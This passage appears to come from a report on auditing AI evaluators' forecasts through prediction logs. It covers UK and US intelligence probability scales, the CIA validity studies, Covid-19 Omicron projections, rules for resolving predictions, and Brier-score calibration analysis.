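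The British and American governments each now have a scale for expressing probability in intelligence assessments. Britain's, the Probability Yardstick, appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), guidance from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that analysts call ICD 203.

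| Kent | PHIA (UK) | ODNI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | Almost certain: 95–99% |
| | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 80–95% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 55–80% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% |
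| | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% |

The two modern scales can describe the same probability differently. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so AISI and its American counterpart would have to choose a scale before writing a joint report.

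PHIA prefers words to numbers because a figure such as 55% can look more precise than the evidence allows. But words are too coarse for an auditor, since "likely" on the American scale covers 55% to 80%. An evaluator can address both concerns by recording the number in a log and using the word in the public report.

Readers may object to numerical probabilities less than critics feared. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began adding percentages to judgments in some of its reports, along with letters for its confidence in the sources. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that the agency surveyed 750 readers and that most of the 128 who replied favoured the percentages, though few liked the letters. The low response rate makes this weak evidence, but the agency kept the percentages in one series of reports until at least August 1977. The practice did not become common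 elsewhere. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found that only 16 gave any quantitative indication of probability, even counting phrases like "close to even".

Confidence is different from probability. One can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. PHIA rates the two separately, and ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. Friedman and Zeckhauser show why the distinction matters with a 2007 estimate on Iran, in which analysts judged "with moderate confidence" that the country had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. A reader could not tell whether the chance of a restart was nearer 20% or 60%.

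### Coding reports that nobody logged

Evaluators have already published years of reports without logging their predictions. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for documents like these. The first step is to extract every statement about a future event under a written rule, keeping close to the original wording even where it is vague. The rule prevents an auditor from choosing only the statements that seem interesting in hindsight.

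Several people read the document and estimate the probability it conveys for each event, regardless of their own beliefs, and the researchers average the estimates. Separate raters, who have seen neither the document nor the probabilities, judge whether each event happened. They can also answer that they don't know or that the statement is too vague to judge.

A 2007 estimate on Iraq said that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Five readers took this to mean an 80%, 85%, 75%, 85% and 70% chance that outside actors would not be a major driver, an average of 79%. The same estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, and three readers gave that statement 70%, 30% and 50%. Reporting only the 50% average would hide how differently they understood it. Lehner and colleagues treat such wide disagreement as evidence that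 a forecast was largely meaningless, which is itself useful to know.

The method worked reasonably well on 14 documents: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two National Intelligence Estimates. Most readers could assign a probability to all but one of the 237 events, and their answers correlated well, although one reader averaged 71% and another 62%. Readers assessed 11 of the documents years after the events, so the outcomes might have influenced their answers. Lehner and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared those documents with three that people had read before the events. AI auditors should still worry about it, because anyone qualified to read a 2024 report on AI capabilities knows roughly what models could do by 2026.

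The method has a bigger gap for AI evaluations because it leaves out conditional forecasts. It would exclude METR's "if trends hold" forecast and many of the other statements that matter most. An auditor would have to code both the forecast and its condition, by asking readers what the condition requires and raters whether it held.

### What goes into a log entry

A prediction log avoids most of this reconstruction because the authors supply the number and the test themselves. The table shows the log's fields, filled in with an invented example. In the example, an evaluator has reported that open-weight models "remain some way from" completing a 30-step cyber range called Harbour.

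| Field | What it holds | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | One statement that events can prove true or false | No open-weight model released by 30 June 2026 will complete Harbour without human help |
| Probability or range | A number or, for a quantity, a range and the chance that it contains the outcome | 70% |
| Conditions | What must hold for the claim to apply, and any disclaimer | Ten attempts per model, each using at most 100 million tokens (small chunks of text). Void if the solution leaks online |
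| Deadline | The last date that counts | 30 June 2026 for releases, 31 July for tests |
| Test for truth | The evidence that would settle the claim | False if any model finishes all 30 steps in any attempt. True if the five strongest open-weight models on the evaluator's coding test all fail. Otherwise impossible to judge |
| Evidence available | What the authors knew, and how good it was | The best open-weight model finished 19 steps. A closed model finished all 30 in two attempts out of ten |
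| Author | Who made the estimate, with any disagreement | Head of cyber testing, 70%. Two reviewers, 60% and 85% |
| Recipients | Who heard the claim, and when | Ministry officials, 14 January. Public, 20 January |
| Version history | Each change, with its date and reason | Version 1, 12 January: 70%. Version 2, 3 March: 45%, after a new model finished 26 steps |

The conditions of a prediction take the most care to record. AISI's explanation of one of its time horizons is a good example. It says that a named model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the model is run in AISI's own testing set-up with a stated token limit and the tasks resemble those in its test. If any of these qualifications were missing, two honest people could disagree about whether the claim was true.

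The evidence field protects the authors from unfair blame. If the Harbour forecast fails because a company releases a far stronger model in May, an auditor can see that in January nobody had reason to expect the release. The list of recipients also matters, because someone who acted on a warning may have changed the outcome.

Old versions of a forecast have to stay visible. A forecaster who moves from 70% in January to 45% in March has learned something and deserves credit for it, but officials who read the January report were working with 70%. ODNI already requires American analysts to state how their major judgments differ from earlier published ones. Evaluators can keep old measurements visible too. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR keeps its original estimates available next to those from its newer, larger set of tasks.

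### Time-stamps, secret entries and missing ones

The date of a prediction is useful only if outsiders can trust it. AISI said in its post that it had reached one of its doubling-time estimates internally in February 2026, before it reported on the two models that exceeded the trend. There is no reason to doubt this, but readers cannot verify it. Publishing each prediction on the day it is made, or depositing a copy with an outside body, would let them confirm the date.

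Evaluators cannot publish everything, because a forecast about a model's ability to help make a weapon may be dangerous or may reveal a company's secrets. They can still prove when they made the forecast by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the text. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text. When the evaluator later reveals the forecast, anyone who sees it can recompute the hash and check that it matches. If the forecast is short, an outsider could guess the claim and try every probability from 1% to 99% until the hash matched, so the evaluator adds a long random sequence to the text before computing the hash and reveals both later.

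Some entries may never be safe to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, separates what evaluators can tell the public from what they can tell trusted bodies such as governments, and from what only the developer needs. A log could use the same tiers, with each entry's hash public and its text open only to an auditor with the right clearance.

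An evaluator could cheat by sealing one entry predicting that a model will pass a test and another predicting that it will fail, then opening only the one that came true. To prevent this, each entry needs a public number and a fixed opening date, and the auditor must see every entry. If each hash also covers the one before it, nobody can remove or alter an old entry without changing every later hash.

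The rule against dropping entries also applies to open ones. Authors may withdraw a prediction, but the entry stays in the log with the date and the reason, and the auditor still counts it for the period when people were relying on it. Lehner and colleagues illustrate what selection can do by comparing published intelligence forecasts to those of someone who assigns probabilities to 100 events but reveals only ten of them, all close to 75%. Even a perfect forecaster would then seem unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

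A record can also have gaps because the evaluator never made an entry. METR says it may skip some models entirely because of limited capacity. That is understandable, but an auditor needs to distinguish a lack of time from a reluctance to publish. A sensible rule would be for evaluators to log every headline finding, try to answer the same few routine questions about every major model, and record a reason for any they leave unanswered.

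### What current guidance asks evaluators to record

Evaluators who follow existing guidance already keep much of the evidence that a log would need. In a best-practice document completed in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs, and to note the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code. If they adjust their prompts to improve performance, it asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. These records would help someone repeat the test years later.

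The network says evaluators should document what they expect each test to measure, but it does not ask them to predict the results. It also advises a small trial run to confirm that results fall broadly within the expected range, without asking anyone to write the range down beforehand. Preregistration, which means fixing a study's plan before collecting data, appears only in the glossary, which calls it best practice and describes it as approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the model begins. A draft report would be a natural place for a forecast of the results.

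ISED doesn't ask for predictions either. Its guidance covers the purpose of an evaluation, the method, the system under test, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It comes closest in its advice on confidence intervals. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, evaluators should report a range of about 74% to 89% for its accuracy on similar questions. That range can be checked against new questions, but it doesn't cover what the model will do once people are using it.

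The advice from France's institute is closer to what a prediction log requires. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision a test will inform and what results would change it. For example, an evaluator who has written down that a score above 60% would delay a release only needs to add the probability of such a score to record a prediction.

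## Deciding whether a prediction came true

Once the deadline for a logged prediction has passed, someone has to resolve it, which means deciding whether it came true. By 1958, Abbot Smith, Sherman Kent's deputy at the Office of National Estimates, had tried to do this for seven years of estimates about the Soviet Union. He wrote that year that in theory one would reread the old papers and note which estimates had turned out true, but that this had proved "in many respects to be impossible". His attempt was part of a programme that American intelligence agencies ran from 1955 to 1962, which is the closest precedent for a track-record audit of AI evaluators.

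### The validity studies

From 1952 the agencies wrote postmortems on their National Intelligence Estimates, and they had completed more than 50 by the end of 1954. The postmortems listed gaps in the available information but did not cover whether the estimates had turned out right. In April 1955 the Intelligence Advisory Committee, made up of the heads of the agencies, approved a second review of each estimate, called a validity study, usually six months to a year later, to judge how good the estimate looked in light of events.

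A study usually began when analysts revised an old estimate. Each contributing agency critiqued the old estimate, the Board of National Estimates combined the critiques, and the committee's representatives agreed on the result. The board or any agency could also request a study at any time, so subjects that analysts seldom revisited could be covered too. The agencies completed four studies in 1955, 26 in 1956, 28 in 1957 and an average of 16 a year after that. About 150 studies covered more than 200 estimates. Unlike an inquiry, the programme covered most of what the agencies had published in those years, including the successes.

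The reviewers described their findings in a page or two, without numbers. They generally called a judgment valid, flawed, or not yet possible to assess. They had no known common standard for choosing between these verdicts, and they also used in-between phrases such as "partially correct". Most of the studies were favourable. One, on Soviet science, listed specific developments that the analysts had missed, but said the main estimates remained valid because intelligence analysts do not expect to predict such things. That conclusion may have been fair, but the agencies were judging their own work, and readers had no way to check their verdicts.

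The reviewers could also be hard on themselves. In 1956, analysts gave a settlement in Algeria within 12 months a somewhat better than even chance. In August 1957, the reviewers found that this had "proved incorrect". They explained that the analysts had overestimated France's willingness to face the situation and had not foreseen the French government's turn to the right, the Suez intervention or the nationalist reaction in France. Because the estimate had a deadline, the reviewers could easily establish that no settlement had come in time. But that didn't show that the odds were wrong. If analysts give 100 events a 55% chance and the odds are exactly right, about 45 of the events will not happen. The reviewers would have needed many similar judgments to show that the analysts' odds were wrong.

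Smith's study of more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union found that most of their hundreds of judgments were sound, but it also named three "truly serious" errors. Analysts had failed to foresee how Soviet policy would change after Stalin's death, the Soviet intervention in the Middle East in 1955, and the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956. Smith blamed a resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change at all. An auditor who worked down a list of predictions might never notice errors like these, because nobody makes predictions about events they have not thought of. To find them, the auditor has to list the main events of the period and then look for each one among the predictions.

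The programme gradually ended, probably in late 1962. The reason does not appear in any declassified memo, though Kent later wrote that his office was dismayed that it had not done the studies more convincingly, and relieved to see them end.

### Smith's case against keeping score

The reasons were probably those Smith gave in a 1969 article, originally classified Secret. He argued that a complete statistical audit was impossible and would not be a fair way to judge the estimates anyway. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) respond to his objections and those of later sceptics one at a time.

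Smith thought that an audit of nearly 20 years of estimates would have to cover at least 25,000 judgments, which is at least 1,250 a year. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up by each checking one judgment a day. This is slightly optimistic, since four people working 250 days a year would check only 1,000. Six people could keep up comfortably, but an audit does not need to check every judgment. If an auditor could resolve a random sample of 400, the share that came true would normally be within five percentage points of the share among all 25,000.

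Smith also pointed to judgments that analysts had hedged with words like "probably". Stephen Marrin, a scholar of intelligence, similarly argues that if the CIA had said Iraq probably had weapons of mass destruction, nobody could say whether it had been accurate. This is true of a single judgment, but Friedman and Zeckhauser would collect all the judgments that analysts called "likely" and count how many came true, then do the same for "unlikely" and "almost certain". If an agency's "likely" events happen no more often than its "unlikely" ones, there is a problem with its judgments, whatever exact probabilities it meant by those words.

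Predictions whose outcomes can't be determined are a bigger problem. In the 1970s, officials scored political estimates for a year and called the result "futile". Half the events never resolved. Many of the others either happened somewhat differently from how analysts had described them or had been almost certain to happen. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that some statements, such as those about a leader's private thinking, can never be resolved. They cite a study in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes could score 1,943 of 2,897 intelligence forecasts, or 67%. Losing a third is serious, but much of the loss is avoidable, because analysts can write more precisely when they know someone will check. Friedman and Zeckhauser also point out that a statement too vague to judge was probably not very useful in the first place.

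Smith's complaint that many judgments were "simply too easy" is harder to answer. He compared an overall success rate to a major-league baseball team's batting average against amateurs. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has said that the agency tracks its judgments and that the numbers look like fielding percentages, not batting averages. Professional fielders succeed well over 90% of the time, partly because most balls that reach them are easy to field. Outsiders cannot tell from Morell's remark whether the CIA's analysts were skilful or their questions were easy. An analyst who always predicted that the Soviet bloc would stay the same might have been right most of the time in the 1950s and still missed everything on Smith's list. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that, before anyone knows the answer to a question, independent raters could judge how predictable it is and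 managers could judge how important it is.

Smith also thought that readers respond to the tone of a whole paper, so checking its sentences one by one could miss the overall impression it gives. A report on an AI model might contain ten accurate test results and still mislead a minister. The remedy is to log the report's main conclusion as a separate prediction and have its authors state it in a way that could be proved wrong.

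Marrin questions more broadly whether accuracy is the right measure at all. It is unrealistic to expect analysts to be right every time, and nobody knows what their success rate is or should be. He does not find the alternatives much better, since people disagree about what intelligence analysis is for. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that accuracy is only one part of quality, and that insight which influences nobody has limited value. But a minister can learn something by comparing this year's success rate with last year's, even without knowing the ideal rate. Friedman and Zeckhauser also argue that having no score harms agencies. After the Arab Spring of 2011, members of Congress held hearings on why the agencies had not seen it coming, and the agencies had no record of their other predictions about the region to show them.

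### A projection whose scenario happened

Smith listed conditional judgments among the hardest to check, and British scientists have since argued over a prominent example. In December 2021, cases of the Omicron variant of Covid-19 were doubling about every two days in England. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) used models from two universities to set out what might happen under three levels of restriction. If the government kept "Plan B", which included home working and face masks, the peak would be 3,000 to 10,000 hospital admissions and 600 to 6,000 deaths a day. The modellers warned, as they had in October, that their scenarios were not forecasts. The government kept Plan B, and the seven-day average of deaths peaked at 202 a day.

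Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell (2024), in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, argue that the disclaimer stopped mattering once the government had made its choice, because a projection becomes a forecast when its scenario happens. By this standard SPI-M-O failed, since even the bottom of its range was three times too high. Some people had read the range as a forecast from the start. For example, a document in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence presents it as what sticking to Plan B "would mean".

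But it is debatable whether the scenario happened. SPI-M-O had assumed that people would behave as they had under similar past measures, and had warned that voluntary changes in behaviour could make a big difference in either direction. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak* (Keeling and Dyson, 2024) found signs of such a change. Keeling and Dyson work at the University of Warwick, whose model was one of the two behind SPI-M-O's range. They measured how quickly Omicron was replacing the earlier Delta variant. In early December, the odds that a positive test was Omicron were rising by about 49% a day. Around 13 December, the increase slowed in all seven English regions, to about 22% a day. If people had become more careful, both variants would have spread less, and the gap between their rates of spread would have shrunk in proportion.

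A slowdown of that size can lower the peak considerably. In a simple model that Keeling and Dyson use as an illustration, halving Omicron's growth rate reduces the peak from 4.4% of the population catching the virus each day to 1.9%. They give three further reasons why hospital admissions peaked lower than many projections: people were infectious for slightly less time than with Delta, an infection was about half as likely to lead to hospital, and the booster campaign sped up. They conclude that predicting the peak from early December's data was "impractical". Those data showed how fast infections were growing, but not how many people could still catch the virus or what share of them would need a hospital bed. The peak in admissions is proportional to both.

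Keeling and Dyson do not discuss deaths, the subject of the most criticism. SPI-M-O gave a partial explanation in a later paper, also in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence. It thought Omicron's lower severity and effective vaccines were highly likely to explain why a smaller share of infected care home residents were dying.

The modellers can therefore say that their scenario never happened, while their critics can say that it did. An auditor can settle this by distinguishing conditions from assumptions. Plan B was a condition, because ministers controlled it and the projection was meant to help them decide. Public behaviour, Omicron's severity and the strength of the boosters were assumptions that the modellers had to make to get an answer. If a wrong assumption excused a projection, hardly any could fail, because modellers can nearly always trace a miss to something they assumed. The auditor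 should record that the condition held and that deaths fell outside the range, and include the modellers' explanation alongside that verdict.

The same rule sometimes works in the modellers' favour. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022) reviews six sets of projections that the Warwick team made as England lifted its restrictions. Up to September 2021, hospital admissions generally fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals. In March the team overestimated how much people would mix, which pushed the projection up, and did not foresee the Delta variant, which kept it down. These errors roughly cancelled, and the data stayed inside the intervals until late August. If the modellers take credit for that result despite the wrong assumptions, they also have to accept the December miss.

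The Warwick team's study is a useful check, but the team judged its own model by eye, without a formal statistical test. In June 2021 its default assumptions led to projections that were too high, while its optimistic assumptions about vaccines fitted the data well. Working out afterwards which assumptions were right is good science, but an auditor could not allow it. Forecasters could then publish several scenarios and be judged on the best one, so they should name their main scenario in advance.

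A projection can also be conditional on a date. The UK government had planned to lift England's last Covid restrictions on 21 June 2021 but waited until 19 July. An auditor should set aside any part of an earlier projection that assumed the June date, even if it matched the data.

SPI-M-O drew its range for deaths from a mixture of scenarios and attached no probability to it, so it was not a confidence interval, though Streicher and colleagues treat it as one. In *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021), the group's chairs wrote that different outcomes "cannot be given prior probabilities" and advised against relying on precise figures. An auditor can say that deaths fell outside the range, but not how confident the modellers had been that they would fall within it.

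The mixture of scenarios also weakens one of Streicher and colleagues' arguments. They divide 6,000 deaths by 10,000 admissions and call the resulting 60% death rate among hospital patients implausible, but the two figures may come from different scenarios. Dividing the lowest figure for deaths by the lowest for admissions gives 20%. That is still twice the 10% England later recorded. It is also higher than the 16% of the Delta wave, so there was reason to doubt the numbers at the time.

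Streicher did better in a forecast posted on 19 December 2021. The forecast used data from South Africa, where the Omicron wave had already peaked, and its worst case was equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England. This suggests that better evidence was available than SPI-M-O used. Judging whether Streicher's method is generally more reliable would require checking all the forecasts Streicher made during the pandemic.

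### Late, partial and vague outcomes

In its statement of 15 December, SPI-M-O also made a prediction that it did not disclaim. The group thought it "highly likely", or 80% to 90% on the British scale, that England would have between 1,000 and 2,000 hospital admissions a day by the end of the year. This prediction was safer because many of the future patients already had the virus. Keeling and Dyson report that early projections departed from the data only in January, so it probably did better than the figures for the peak. But to resolve it properly, an auditor would have to know whether SPI-M-O meant any single day, 31 December or a weekly average, since each could give a different answer when admissions are rising fast.

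A prediction can be right about an event but wrong about its date. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that forecasters in early 2022 consistently expected Omicron to peak about two weeks later than it did. The error mattered to Australian officials because so many workers were ill that food supplies were suffering, but it would make little difference to someone planning the next year's vaccine orders. Forecasters can record two predictions, one that the wave will peak by the end of the season and another that gives a range of dates for the peak.

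Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the need for deadlines with Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria. People could argue for years about whether a prediction that Assad would probably fall "soon" had come true, but not about one that said "by 31 December 2015". Assad fell in December 2024, so an auditor should mark the prediction with the 2015 deadline as false and record that the event came nearly nine years late. An evaluator whose predictions tend to come true a month after the deadline is much more useful than one whose predictions never come true, because readers can adjust for a consistent delay.

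When an outcome remains in doubt, Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that the auditor could record it as a fraction, such as 0.5 if the event seems as likely as not to have happened. This keeps more predictions in the audit, but under the usual scoring method, a forecaster who had given the event a 50% chance would get a perfect score on a question that nobody could answer. It is safer to leave such cases out of the score and count them separately. Forecasters can prepare for partial success by splitting the claim. If a model might finish only some of a 30-step hacking exercise, they can give one probability for reaching step 20 and another for finishing.

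Splitting a prediction into separate claims does not help if the wording is as vague as "extremely high". In July 2021 SPI-M-O wrote that the prevalence of infection would "almost certainly remain extremely high" for the rest of the summer. Reported cases had just peaked at about 45,000 a day, and they fell to around 30,000 from August. Streicher and colleagues count this as an error, though they concede that the phrase is vague. Someone else could reasonably call 30,000 cases a day extremely high. A prediction is unresolvable if two fair-minded judges could disagree about it solely because of its wording, and its writer is responsible for that.

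### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The validity studies noted that a good estimate could prompt action that made it wrong. In 1955 analysts suggested that Brazil would move further to the left. It kept to a moderate course, and the reviewers thought this was partly because the United States had decided to give it substantial economic aid. The study of estimates on India noted that some predictions might have been good ones that failed because American policy changed afterwards, perhaps in response to the estimate.

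Marking such warnings false penalises advisers whose warnings helped prevent harm, but an auditor who excused every warning that was followed by precautions would miss nearly every false alarm, because somebody nearly always takes precautions. Dates can help show whether a forecast changed behaviour. In December, behaviour seems to have changed around the 13th, but SPI-M-O did not publish its projected range for deaths until the 18th, so the published range cannot have caused the change. Earlier warnings about Omicron, the start of Plan B on 8 December and the approach of Christmas may have contributed, but Keeling and Dyson say they cannot separate the causes using their data.

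Advisers can make the auditor's job easier by stating in advance which action would prevent the harm. For example, they might predict that hospitals will fill unless the government closes schools by a certain date. If the schools close, the prediction is void. If they stay open and the hospitals do not fill, the prediction was wrong, even if the warning made some people more careful. Advisers can also predict something that can be measured before any precautions take effect, such as the number of infections a week later. If that prediction is badly wrong, their claim to have prevented a disaster is weaker.

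### Applying this to AI evaluations

Better tools can also overturn an AI evaluator's finding about a system that has not changed. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model cannot complete a certain hacking exercise, and a year later another team gets the same model to complete it. The first team was right that the model failed under its test conditions, but was already wrong when it concluded that the model lacked the ability. Friedman and Zeckhauser count uncertain judgments about the present as estimates, just like predictions about the future, so the evaluator's conclusion belongs in the log too.

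A claim that a model lacks an ability is much easier to disprove than to prove. One success proves that the model has the ability, but failures don't rule it out. If a model fails in all ten attempts, its real success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts would lower that limit to 3%, but only for the same tools and instructions. A log entry therefore needs an agreed end point, such as a second test a year later by a different team with a stated budget. If the model fails again, the judges can accept the claim. If nobody runs the second test, the claim is unresolvable and the evaluator should get no credit for it.

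The authors also have to say whether tools invented after the first test count. They should count for an open-weight model, because people will keep using the model with new tools. If the developer will withdraw a model within months, a fair retest would use only the new tools that became available before the withdrawal.

Risk ratings are hard to check because a warning can lead people to prevent the harm. If an evaluator says that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the developer may have added safeguards because of it. If the developer keeps a copy of the model without the new safeguards, an auditor with access can test whether it gives the dangerous help that the evaluator described.

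Testing what a model can do without safeguards would not show whether anyone would have used its help to hurt people. Evaluators should therefore make two predictions, one about what the model can do without safeguards and another about the harm that will occur with them. Testers can resolve the first, but the second depends on real incidents, and for the gravest risks there may be none for years. A low-risk rating may also lead a company to monitor its model less closely and so miss the misuse that would have proved the rating wrong.

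### Rules for resolving predictions

An auditor could deal with all of these cases using four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True | The stated conditions held and the claim was right, even if an assumption behind it was wrong | Hospital admissions in spring 2021 that fell within the March projection's interval |
| False | The stated conditions held and the claim was wrong by the deadline, whatever the reason | The December 2021 range for deaths |
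| Void | A condition stated in the log did not hold | A projection for early July 2021 that relied on restrictions ending on 21 June |
| Unresolvable | The wording is too vague or the evidence is missing | "Extremely high" infections; an AI ability that nobody tested again |

Two people who had no part in the prediction should independently decide whether it came true. They should see the claim, its conditions and the evidence, but not the probability, since knowing that the evaluator was 95% sure might sway them in a close case. If they disagree about the facts, a third judge can decide. If they disagree about what the claim means, the verdict should be "unresolvable", because a majority vote would only hide the ambiguity.

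The auditor should publish how often the two judges agreed, along with how often they would have agreed by chance. If each judge marks 80% of predictions true and the rest false, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so 70% agreement would suggest that their verdicts were little better than random.

The judges should also date each verdict and be able to change it when new evidence appears. Smith warned that words like "right" and "correct" were provisional when applied to his estimates, since he could be perfectly sure of only a fairly small number of them. In AI, new evidence could come from a better test or from an incident that a company had not disclosed. If the judges change a verdict, they should keep the old one on the record with the reason for the change.

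Finally, the auditor should publish the number of unresolvable predictions beside the results. Suppose an evaluator made 100 predictions, of which 40 were true, 10 were false and 50 were unresolvable. It could advertise a success rate of 80%, but the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how many of the unresolvable predictions were true. With only 10 unresolvable predictions and the same 80% success rate among the rest, the overall rate would be between 72% and 82%.

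## Scoring a set of predictions

When the judges have finished, the auditor has a list of claims, each with a stated probability and a verdict. The auditor drops the void and unresolvable claims and scores the rest 1 if they came true and 0 if they did not. The share that came true means little without the stated probabilities. An evaluator whose claims came true eight times in ten judged its own knowledge well if it gave each one an 80% chance, but was overconfident if it gave each one 99%.

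### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An auditor checks it by grouping claims by stated probability and calculating the share of each group that came true. An evaluator that gave ten claims an 80% chance looks overconfident if only six came true, and may have been underconfident if all ten did.

Discrimination is the extent to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone could forecast a 20% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts would have no discrimination, because they would be the same on wet days and dry ones, and so they would not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

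The Brier score reflects both qualities. For each claim, the auditor subtracts the outcome from the probability and squares the result, then averages over all the claims:

B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of claims, fᵢ is the probability stated for claim i, and oᵢ is its outcome, 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

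Take the evaluator that made ten claims at 80%, of which six came true. Each true claim adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each false one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64:

B = (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28

That score is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, because the evaluator was too confident, even though it was right six times out of ten. If it had stated 60% each time, it would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

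Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states f, the score they should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Forecasters cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when they state what they believe. Scoring by the unsquared gap would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 60% would expect an average gap of 0.48 from saying 60%, but only 0.40 from saying 100%.

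Scores from different studies may not be on the same scale. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of forecasters in a geopolitical tournament, adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so its scores run from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gave 75% to an event that happened scores 0.125 on that scale and 0.0625 by the formula above.

A single score does not show what a forecaster did wrong. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a standard method to split it into three parts, B = V − D + C:

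V = ō(1 − ō)

D = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

C = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²

Here ō is the share of all claims that came true. Group k contains the Nₖ claims that the forecaster gave probability fₖ, and ōₖ is the share of them that came true. V measures how mixed the outcomes were, which is outside the forecaster's control. It is also the score of someone who gave every claim probability ō. D measures discrimination, so higher is better, and C measures miscalibration, so lower is better.

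For the ten claims at 80%, V is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, D is 0 because there is only one group, and C is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, so the score is 0.28. Suppose the evaluator had instead given 80% to five of the claims, four of which came true, and 40% to the other five, two of which came true. V would still be 0.24, but D would rise to 0.04 because the evaluator separated the likelier claims from the others, and C would fall to 0 because each probability matched the share of claims that came true. The score would improve to 0.20.

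### What the Canadian studies found

Mandel and Barnes applied these formulas to the work of 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Barnes had directed the division. Mandel explained in Policy Options that Barnes had given the analysts a fixed set of terms and assigned each a probability, so "almost certain" meant nine chances in ten. The analysts recorded the numbers in internal drafts, but the finished reports contained only the words.

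The reports, from March 2005 to December 2011, contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Analysts had assigned numbers to 1,943 of these, and 1,562 had a clear outcome. After a few more exclusions, Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514. Friedman and Zeckhauser put the share of forecasts that could be scored at 67%, counting every forecast with a number. The share falls to 54% if the outcome must also be clear.

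Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes and agreed on 90% of a sample of 50 that both judged. The analysts' Brier score was 0.074 (V = 0.240, D = 0.182, C = 0.016), so their forecasts were far better than giving every event the same chance. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of their forecasts. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling events that happened from those that did not.

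Yirka (2014) misreported the main result in a news story, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, writing that the unit was "right 76 percent of the time". In the paper, 76% is D divided by V, the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explained. This can differ greatly from the share of forecasts that were right. In the invented example that scored 0.20, D divided by V is 17%, although the forecasts for seven of the ten claims were on the right side of 50%.

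The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. On average, their probabilities were about eight percentage points closer to 50% than they should have been. The gap was larger for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policymakers, which Mandel and Barnes attribute to professional caution.

Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes moved most forecasts one step further from 50% on the division's scale, so 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they tested the correction on the same forecasts they used to choose it, so it would probably do less well on new ones. The correction also turns "almost certain" into certainty, which no evaluator should claim about a dangerous AI system. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own forecasts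 before copying it.

Leaving out the unclear forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When Mandel and Barnes put back those with ambiguous outcomes and counted them as partly true, the score rose to 0.090, which is still good. The score was also good, at 0.097, when they separately put back the forecasts without numbers and treated each as a 50% forecast.

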